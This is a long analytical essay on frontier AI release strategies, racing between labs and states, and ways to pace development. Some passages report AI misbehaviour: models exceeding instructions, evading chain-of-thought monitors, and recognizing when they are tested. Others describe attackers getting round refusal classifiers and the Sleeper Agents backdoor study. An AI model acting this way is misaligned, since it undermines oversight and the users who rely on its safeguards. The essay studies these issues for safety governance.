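Ilya Sutskever chose almost the opposite plan after he left OpenAI in 2024. He and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* quotes the company's website as promising "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". SSI would sell nothing before then, which its founders said would shield their work from short-term commercial pressure, such as product deadlines and the need to answer a rival's launch, and let them "scale in peace".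 According to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), SSI then published no research for two years.

Companies that sell models face commercial pressure. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release for further tests while he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. The tests took almost a week and showed that the model was less dangerous than the staff had feared. Amodei still called the decision to delay "painful", according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Altman gave safety as his reason for not taking OpenAI public in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026). Anthropic did go public that year, and Tech Trenches notes that the company warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could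 slow its progress compared with rivals.

Although SSI has no customers, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reports that some of its investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. SSI also has far less money than the leaders. Singh puts its total funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, while Anthropic raised $81 billion from its stock market listing alone. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that SSI has a deal for Nvidia's newest computing platform. In most race models only the winner's caution protects anyone, so SSI's plan helps only if the company reaches superintelligence first on a much smaller budget, or if others copy its methods.

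Sutskever has since moved towards gradual release. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now attached more importance to releasing AI in steps and in advance, because people struggle to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. He added that even a company that went straight for superintelligence would release it gradually. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said the company was about to launch its first model, but no public launch seems to have followed.

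Globes, citing unnamed experts, says SSI's model may update its own weights as it reads. This is little more than rumour. If it is true, staged release would be a particular problem for SSI, because the model would keep changing after testers had approved it.

### What rivals learn, and what the public doesn't

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude but kept testing it privately instead of releasing it, hoping to avoid a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei suspected that it was right but said it was "not totally clear-cut". When a rival is that close, a company that holds back can delay a race by only a few months, and it may give up the money it needs to compete later. ChatGPT also alerted regulators to AI, which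 supports OpenAI's argument about giving society time.

Rivals can learn a lot from even a limited release. Anthropic at first gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview, yet Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI was now strategically important to nations. Governments that had doubted this had a reason to spend more. But a limited release does give rivals fewer outputs for distillation. Constantin (2026) writes in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic also turned away companies under Chinese control, giving up some sales to protect its lead.

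A model that stays inside the company can still speed up the race. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, and said it had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The public therefore had no access to a model noticeably better at the work that matters most for recursive self-improvement. Axios adds that the overall improvement was smaller than the earlier jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

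Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have kept Model 2 private because it had specialized the model for internal work, judged it too dangerous to release, or worried that a release would speed up other companies. Withholding the model protected the public from misuse but did not slow Anthropic's own research. It may even have sped that research up, because computers that would have served customers were free for other work. An analyst told Axios that if Anthropic kept going internally while its rivals slowed down, it would most likely reach AGI first.

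Anthropic at least told people that the model existed and how it performed. This is better than the secrecy Kokotajlo fears, and it gives rivals nothing to distil. But outsiders couldn't use the model, so they had to rely on the company's description.

### Releasing part of a system

OpenAI accepts that some systems may be too dangerous for an ordinary release. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company might then confine a model to controlled settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI has made instead of the AI itself. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* examines this passage. Releasing only the results would suit an oracle especially well. A company could publish a vaccine design, for example, without letting anyone else put questions to the system that produced it, though rivals would still learn that such a system was possible.

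GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, combined several of these limits. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. It scored 100% on one hacking test, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. OpenAI trained the public version to refuse advanced hacking tasks, such as finding unknown flaws in software, and planned to give a few trusted defenders looser access. It also released the model in phases, starting with organizations in Daybreak, its access programme for cybersecurity. Paying customers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. That is enough time to catch faults that show up immediately, but not for defenders to repair much of the world's software.

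Companies often enforce refusals with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse and stop the main model from answering. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the classifiers for hacking, biology and distillation in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Suppose one hacking-related request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 95% of attackers' requests and 2% of everyone else's. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 from attackers and about 20,000 from honest users. An attacker who reworded a request 50 times would still have about a 92% chance of getting an answer at least once, if the attempts were independent. The company can reduce that chance by watching for repeated attempts and banning the user, but it can't do this once it has published the weights.

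Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* considers Anthropic's cautious roll-out of Fable 5 justified but says that somebody apparently got around the safeguards shortly after the release. The model's deployment was then paused. Seven days into the pause, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that nobody can cleanly separate attack from defence in software. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw has to find it first, just as an attacker does. In his view, a company that wants to stop people from getting around its classifiers must either allow many similar requests or remove much of the model's coding ability.

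Tiered access avoids part of this problem because the company considers who is asking as well as what they ask. A vetted hospital can have its own software searched for flaws, while a stranger can't. But the company then has to prevent customers from losing their passwords or passing on what they find, and it gains power over who is well defended. Small organizations may wait longest for help even though they have the weakest defences.

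Developers can also delay the whole model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns, including about unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI gave up more than it would have by limiting only hacking requests, because a model that exceeds its instructions can cause trouble for honest customers too. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. It isn't clear how much safer the newer model is, given its results on evading chain-of-thought monitors.

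Accounts of Anthropic's hold on releases in November 2026 differ. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the company put off only some of them, until it can better detect and prevent misuse. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also describes a partial hold, which fits better with the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The hold is separate from the six-week training delay, although the summary of Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the six weeks as a delay in release.

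*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the pause in launches among Anthropic's voluntary steps, so the company can end it whenever it judges its safeguards good enough. The earlier hold on Mythos Preview was also voluntary. Anthropic said at the time that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the hold, in a statement quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*. Rivals can't count on such restraint, because no published rule sets when it will start or stop.

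### A system that could resist correction

Gradual release depends on people noticing a fault, surviving it and correcting it, but a superintelligence might hide a fault until nobody could correct it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, raises this kind of objection in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. MIRI argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that, whereas OpenAI's approach is to work it out along the way. OpenAI could reply that people will learn how to prevent it by studying real systems. The disagreement is largely about whether the last system before a dangerous one would be similar enough to learn from.

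Some evidence supports OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at the company trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With their best method, GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its teacher. Weaker overseers may therefore be able to train a stronger system to outperform them. The method was much less effective at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, and GPT-4 had no apparent reason to resist the training.

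In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organizations trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Some of the training taught models to recognize the trigger more accurately. The experiment shows that a correction can appear to work while the fault remains. It doesn't show how often such a fault would arise by accident, because the researchers created this one deliberately.

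Lessons have also gone out of date between ordinary generations of models. In March 2026, OpenAI wasn't very worried about models controlling their chains of thought, but six months later GPT-6 Astra was far better at it. In July, OpenAI described a long-running model whose persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted. Limited internal use exposed the model's failures, as OpenAI's theory predicts, but only after it had misbehaved.

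Developers could measure how well lessons from earlier models apply to later ones by forecasting publicly, before each new model, how often it will evade monitors, exceed its instructions or get around its safeguards. A series of accurate forecasts would support small further steps, and a badly wrong one would be a reason to hold the next model back. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence about the first system that people couldn't correct, because it would come entirely from systems that they could.

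## One project or several

A developer that holds back a model has to consider what its rivals will do in the meantime. It can try to outrun them, set an example, agree on standards with them, merge with them, or stand aside and help another project finish. In October 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed some of these options with staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*.

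Sam Altman described three ways the race could end, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). An international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites could check every model above a set level of capability. The leading companies could merge, or do their most advanced research through one institution that supplies models to member countries. Or one company could automate its own research, become strong enough to cut off its rivals' computing power, and, in his words, "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman prefers the first and called the third "terrible", according to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

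Altman named the merger after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the single winner after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Neither man is calling for the plan named after him. Hassabis currently proposes an industry standards body. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 about burning every GPU only to show how drastic an action it would take to stop others from building dangerous AI.

According to two unnamed people, Altman also told staff that OpenAI can't give up its competitive position while it waits for others to agree. This isn't official policy, but if every leading company takes the same view, they'll have to negotiate while still racing.

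### Standing aside

OpenAI's 2018 Charter warns of a race late in AGI development that leaves no time for precautions. OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

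In the 2013 race model, such a promise helps by removing the leader's closest competitor. If the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team and 0.3 ahead of the third, and enmity is 0.5, the second team's withdrawal raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.6. Any help from the second team would raise it further. But OpenAI would have to decide for itself that a rival was careful and likely to succeed, and a company in a close race has reasons to doubt both. The promise might also encourage teams to rush, because OpenAI would help whichever careful project got close first.

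The five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) don't include the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) concludes that the company will no longer step aside. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June and the new principles don't withdraw it. However, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its policy agenda that month that the five new principles guide its work, and Altman's remarks in October are hard to reconcile with the old promise. Altman gives no reason for leaving the promise out, although the new principles commit OpenAI to explaining why its principles change.

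### Setting an example

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top". The company tries to show that a responsible practice is possible, and relies on market pressure to make others adopt it. He says this is different from racing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Some of the pressure comes from recruits who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, and Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Publication works more directly, since other companies can copy a published safety technique and detailed risk reports help the public oversee the industry. Amodei thinks people underestimate these effects because they are scattered and often unspoken.

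Embedded evaluators are probably the best public example, since Altman promised them soon after Amodei did. But the attack on Hugging Face had already put OpenAI under pressure to accept more scrutiny, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed.

Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the field, so the strategy has to achieve a good deal just to offset this. If Anthropic's presence shortened the time before superintelligence by 20%, for example, the industry would have to do 25% more safety work each month to reach the same total. A rival can also copy a test or a risk report with fairly little effort, but it may fall behind if it copies a delay.

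Mowshowitz mainly replies that Anthropic's idea of the "top" is "woefully inadequate". If so, the strategy could succeed completely and still leave every company unsafe. He also worries that applicants who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may praise practices they don't much care about, which would mislead the companies they turn down, though he thinks the results are usually good anyway. His more serious complaint is that Amodei promises to stop if AI can't be built safely, but doesn't explain why he thinks it can be or how he would find out that he was wrong.

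### Sharing standards

In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set safety standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Hassabis proposed the idea, modeling it on the organization through which American brokers regulate themselves. He wanted industry to provide most of the money and companies to start by volunteering their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to start the body without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Huxiu adds that they disagree about whether the body should test models itself or leave testing to independent evaluators.

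A minimum standard can make a race considerably safer, but only if it binds every serious competitor. A voluntary body can't bind a company that refuses to join, and tests before release wouldn't cover a model like the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

Smaller companies have a different objection. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies of using safety as cover for a "cartel". His company competes with them, but his concern is reasonable, because a test that costs every company the same burdens small ones much more. In most race models, having fewer competitors means less risk, so rules that drove out small rivals might make the race safer while giving the remaining companies more power.

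### One Western project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, examines how putting all Western AGI development in a single project would affect racing within the West, racing with China, security and the concentration of power. Forethought describes the analysis as a rough note.

Merging Western companies into a single project would reduce competition within the West, though teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also restrain the companies without merging them. A merger would remove some useful competition, because rival companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers want and can recognize them.

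The effect on racing with China is less clear. Pooling the West's computing power would speed up its work and perhaps lengthen its lead, which would leave more time to slow down near the end. Merging three equal companies would triple the computing power available for one model, which equals almost six months of growth in effective compute at the tenfold yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate. But China could respond by merging its own companies, and three equal Chinese companies would gain just as much.

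Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could also slow the Western project. If they made it a fifth slower than its rival, it would lose a six-month gain after 30 months. Forethought notes that China might try to disrupt the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, its leaders might also find it politically hard to pause, even with a long lead.

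One project would have fewer systems to defend, more money for security, and closer help from the government. But it would be a more valuable target, so serious attacks might start earlier. A very large project could also have as many employees and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. Governments could instead require strong security at every company without merging them. Forethought thinks a merger would probably make the weights harder to steal but give thieves a stronger motive. A merger might therefore keep the weights from weaker attackers without stopping China.

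Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. The single project would have more resources than any of its predecessors, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It wouldn't have to sell its best systems to keep up with a competitor, so the rest of society might get less use of advanced AI. It would also be closer to the government, which could make a coup easier, particularly if somebody secretly trained the system to be loyal to them and no rival experts were able to notice.

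Some of these problems have partial remedies. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, while the law could require the project to be open about its capabilities and forbid it to lobby politicians. Forethought points out that such rules would be easier to reverse than competition, because a company that faces rivals has to sell good products to survive. It also asks what would make a project with enormous power keep obeying the rules.

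Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but guesses that it would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. The guess depends partly on its judgement that governments could feasibly regulate the harmful effects of racing between several companies. In November 2026 Amodei was still proposing such regulation, and the White House accord was voluntary. This makes having several projects look worse than Forethought expected, but it doesn't show that a merged project would be easier to restrain.

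### A government project or a company open to investors

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to take charge of the leading effort by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts with existing companies. He argued that a private company could not protect superintelligence from foreign states or be trusted to command it. He also wanted the US to lead China by a year or two, rather than a month or two, to leave time for safety work. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

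*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model closer to current practice. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. In the single-company version, the United States might subsidise the company and let it buy its competitors. Foreign governments, including US rivals, might each own up to about 20%. The company would put data centres in several countries and use every available legal protection to make it hard for any government to seize it.

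| | Government project | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The state, or companies under its direction | Shareholders around the world |
| Who can halt it | The government that wants it to win | The host government, as regulator |
| What other countries get | Whatever the government offers them | Profits, votes and perhaps data centres |
| Main attraction | Strong security and public authority | Rivals gain from its success |
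| Main weakness | Rivals may see it as a threat | Governments may break their promises |

Bostrom's main reason is that property rights are older and better tested than an institution invented for AGI would be. Powerful investors would want to protect those rights, and rival countries could share in the profits instead of starting their own risky projects. In the 2013 model's terms, owning shares would lower a rival's enmity.

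Bostrom also argues that open ownership would be fairer to the rest of the world. He compares the two models by their Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that share ownership worldwide is slightly less unequal, with a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, and taxes on profits would spread the gains further.

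The comparison is less informative about who would be in control. Bostrom's example includes shares with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of all shares, with 1,000 votes per share, and the public held the other 99%, with one vote per share, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom's figures are only illustrations, and he would like votes to be widely spread too, but a company could adopt wide ownership without giving most owners much control.

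The harder problem is that a government, once it saw what the technology could do, might break its promise not to seize the company. Foreign data centres might discourage a seizure, but they would give spies and thieves more sites to attack. A 20% stake would also do little to reassure a rival that expected the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's plan is more convincing if AGI mainly makes its owners rich than if it lets one country dominate the others, which is the case Aschenbrenner had in mind.

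### Should a state race to win?

The usual argument for a national race is that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else, so each country must try to be first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this premise for the sake of argument and try to show that it is a reason not to race. They describe three dangers that a racing state would have to survive, one after another.

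The first is war. If superintelligence could disable nuclear deterrents, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project's data centres or chip factories before the project finished. The leader could avoid this threat only if the rival didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. But the case for racing depends on states understanding the stakes, a project this large would be hard to hide, and a rival that expects to win is probably close behind.

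The state also has to keep control of what it builds. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that the system would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since slower growth would let other countries keep up. In theory, loss of control is also most likely when growth is very fast. Finally, whoever commanded such a system could use it against opponents at home. If a state had a 90% chance of avoiding war, after that an 80% chance of keeping control, and after that a 70% chance of remaining a democracy, its chance of achieving all three would be only about 50%.

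Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war. They agree that states have attacked rivals they expected to become too powerful, and that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless. They also describe ways a war could begin even if no country planned to stop the research. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might think they would win. A country that feared losing its deterrent might let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

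In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more broadly that supporters of racing underestimate its dangers and overestimate the prize, because winning may not bring complete domination. They think international cooperation, perhaps combined with deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk. Both also wrote the October 2026 paper with Rendall, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent support.

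Supporters of a race can avoid Katzke and Futerman's argument by rejecting its premise. A country might want to lead in AI for ordinary economic or military reasons, without expecting to dominate anyone. But the country could then survive coming second, which weakens the case for taking extreme risks to come first.

### If a rival races anyway

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose joint restraint is worth 3 to a state, racing alone 2, both racing 1, and holding back alone 0. The state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth the most, perhaps 4, and the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

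Inspections make restraint less risky. If inspections caught a cheating rival early enough 80% of the time, and the state could then rejoin the race on equal terms, it should hold back unless it thought the chance of cheating was above about 83%. Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This is the weakest part of their case, because in 2026 the companies most likely to build superintelligence have millions of ordinary customers. Inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary business within the same company.

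The strongest reply to all these papers is that a rival may race regardless of what anyone else does. In that case, racing is the better choice even in the trust dilemma, since 1 is better than 0. Amodei made a similar argument in September 2026, when he wrote that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", among other costs. In November he wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first.

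Even against a determined rival, racing can be a mistake if it adds too much danger. Suppose the rival will race regardless, and that going as fast as possible raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 80% but also raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 35%. If a catastrophe is worth 0, a safe win 1 and a rival's safe win 0.2, racing is better, at about 0.55 against 0.48 for a slower approach. If a rival's safe win is worth 0.5, the slower approach is slightly better, at 0.60 against 0.59. Whether racing is better depends on how much danger the extra speed adds and how bad it would be to lose, as well as on whether the rival will stop.

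The evidence that China will race regardless is also weak. Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although outsiders can't be sure of its intentions and a breakthrough could change them. China's speed also depends partly on distillation from American models, so Chinese developers would have less to copy if the leading American developers slowed down.

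Claims that a rival will never stop can also help cause a race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which gives Chinese leaders a reason to expect little restraint from the United States. In a trust dilemma, that expectation alone can make them race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports American limits on chip exports but thinks treating China as an enemy makes a good outcome less likely.

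Mowshowitz believes the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it, and presumes Amodei wouldn't. If that is right, Amodei's case for continuing depends on AI's benefits and his confidence that it can be built safely, and a verifiable promise from China wouldn't be enough to persuade him to support such a pause.

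## How fast to proceed

A developer that can't persuade its rivals to pause still has to decide how long to wait before each new step. Waiting gives its researchers time to make the system safer, but it also gives a less careful rival time to finish first. If safety were all that mattered, the developer should wait another month whenever

d > h × x,

where d is how much a month's work would lower its own risk of a catastrophic accident, h is the chance that a rival overtakes it during that month, and x is how much riskier the rival's system would be than its own.

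Suppose the developer's risk is 20% now and would be 19% after another month of work. In that month, a rival has a 5% chance of overtaking it with a system that carries a 29% risk. The work removes 1 point of risk, and the chance of being overtaken adds back 0.5 points (5% of the 10-point difference between 29% and 19%). The developer should therefore wait, since this lowers the overall risk from 20% to 19.5%. If each further month of work removes a fifth less risk than the one before, the developer should wait three months in total and then go ahead.

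These numbers are invented, and small changes reverse the answer. With three such rivals instead of one, the chance that at least one overtakes the developer is about 14% a month. That adds 1.4 points of risk, so the developer should launch at once. The same is true if it has one rival but believes that rival's system would be 25 points riskier than its own. Two companies that each believed this about the other would both rush, although they couldn't both be right.

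The rule counts only accidents, so it leaves out the benefits people lose while waiting. If superintelligence would prevent most deaths and an accident would kill everyone, the present generation loses up to about 0.08 points for each month of delay, a twelfth of the world's yearly death rate. In the first example, the loss from waiting rises from 0.5 to about 0.58, still well below 1. The rule also leaves out who would control the winning system, which matters a great deal to governments.

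In practice, the chance of being overtaken also depends on how rivals respond. A rival that sees the developer wait might slow down too, or might speed up because it now has a chance to win. Waiting lowers the risk only if the developer uses the time well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to spend the extra time on "serious preventative controls", which still seemed to be missing.

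### Four ways to slow down

A developer can slow its research before it has a finished system, and each way of doing so lets some of the work continue.

| Brake | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed pretraining run | The start of one large training run | Research, and further training of existing models |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to make later models more capable | The same research with the previous model |
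| Cap on research computing | Experiments and training above a set amount of computing power | Research that needs few chips, and service to customers |
| Capability ceiling | Development past a measured level, until developers meet a safety condition | Everything below that level, at full speed |

Delaying a pretraining run slows research least, because a later run can use what researchers learn in the meantime. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. At that rate, a developer who waited six weeks would get about 13% more out of the same chips.

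A waiting period slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 25% faster than the old one did. During a 60-day waiting period, they do with the old model what would have taken 48 days with the new one, so they lose 12 days. If the new model made them twice as fast, they would lose 30. In general, a waiting period of w days costs

w × (1 − old speed/new speed)

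days per model, as long as it ends before the next model is ready. These losses add up over successive models, and they grow if each new model brings a bigger jump in speed.

A cap on research computing slows experiments as well as large training runs. In Gan's example, such a cap nearly quadrupled the time to superhuman AI science. The main difficulty is that better algorithms get more out of every chip. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, explains that algorithmic research is also much harder to monitor or prevent than the use of computing power (Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*). If an agreement missed 1% of the world's AI chips and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after about four years the missed chips could do as much as all the world's AI chips can do now. The agreement might last longer, since researchers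 need chips to test their ideas and a cap would therefore probably slow algorithms too.

A capability ceiling slows developers only once they reach it. Amodei wants a law that would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that regulators would have to make contested judgements about which models to block. Inspectors could count chips more easily than they could judge a model's safety, but the same number of chips produces a more dangerous model every year.

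### What Anthropic did in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also planned to check how a major new algorithm would affect safety and monitorability before using it in training.

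Anthropic adopted a waiting period as well. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency lengthen the period substantially. He compares the idea to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

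METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, six weeks now bring about as much of this progress as three months did then. Amodei calls the delay substantial because the leading American companies are so close together.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. It had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. The delay is probably real, since Anthropic could face legal trouble if that statement was false. But Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus also said Anthropic's call to pace the frontier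 "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

### How much time the brakes buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much these measures would delay more advanced AI. Lifland reports that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues during it. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The waiting periods cause longer delays in the model, as the table shows. For the last row, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's latest model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

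| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI as good as the best people at AI research, so that it can fully automate the work | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

Lifland describes his assumptions for the longer wait as generous. The wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. The estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and both analyses use the same underlying model to produce them, so an error in that model would affect both. The estimates are more useful for comparing the brakes than for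 predicting dates.

Anthropic's pretraining delay got most of the press coverage and may have reduced the company's lead more than the 14-day rule. But in the model, the delay postpones new capabilities by far less than the rule would if Anthropic followed it throughout the period of rapid progress. The delay may still be worthwhile, because Anthropic used the time to protect its weights, and these estimates measure only when capabilities arrive.

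Amodei wrote in September that if pacing provided "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived, it could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals would provide far less time than that. They find that each day of a 60-day waiting period delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of almost six months, though longer periods seem to add slightly less delay per day. The agency in Amodei's plan could set such a period, but he hasn't proposed one.

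Olle Häggström is much harsher. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a plan for slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, he thought 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50 (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He wants the car to stop. For the sake of argument, he assumes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because the previous model would keep working during each wait.

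A waiting period also gives people time to study a new model before it helps build its successor. This could prevent a fault from passing to the next generation, even if the wait delayed superintelligence by only a few weeks. Lifland values the 14-day rule as practice, too. A company that has never kept a new model out of its research for two weeks may struggle to do so for six months.

### A ceiling based on log-perplexity

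A capability ceiling needs a measure that every developer can use. Pachocki suggests log-perplexity, alongside other measurements, and his November post for OpenAI relates the company's scores to what its models could do.

| Log-perplexity | Model | What appeared around this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of a chain of thought |
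| Below 0.8 | Later models | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model OpenAI doesn't name | New results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | None yet disclosed | Unknown |

At a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a model would give the right token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 50%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities in that range, but he doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested.

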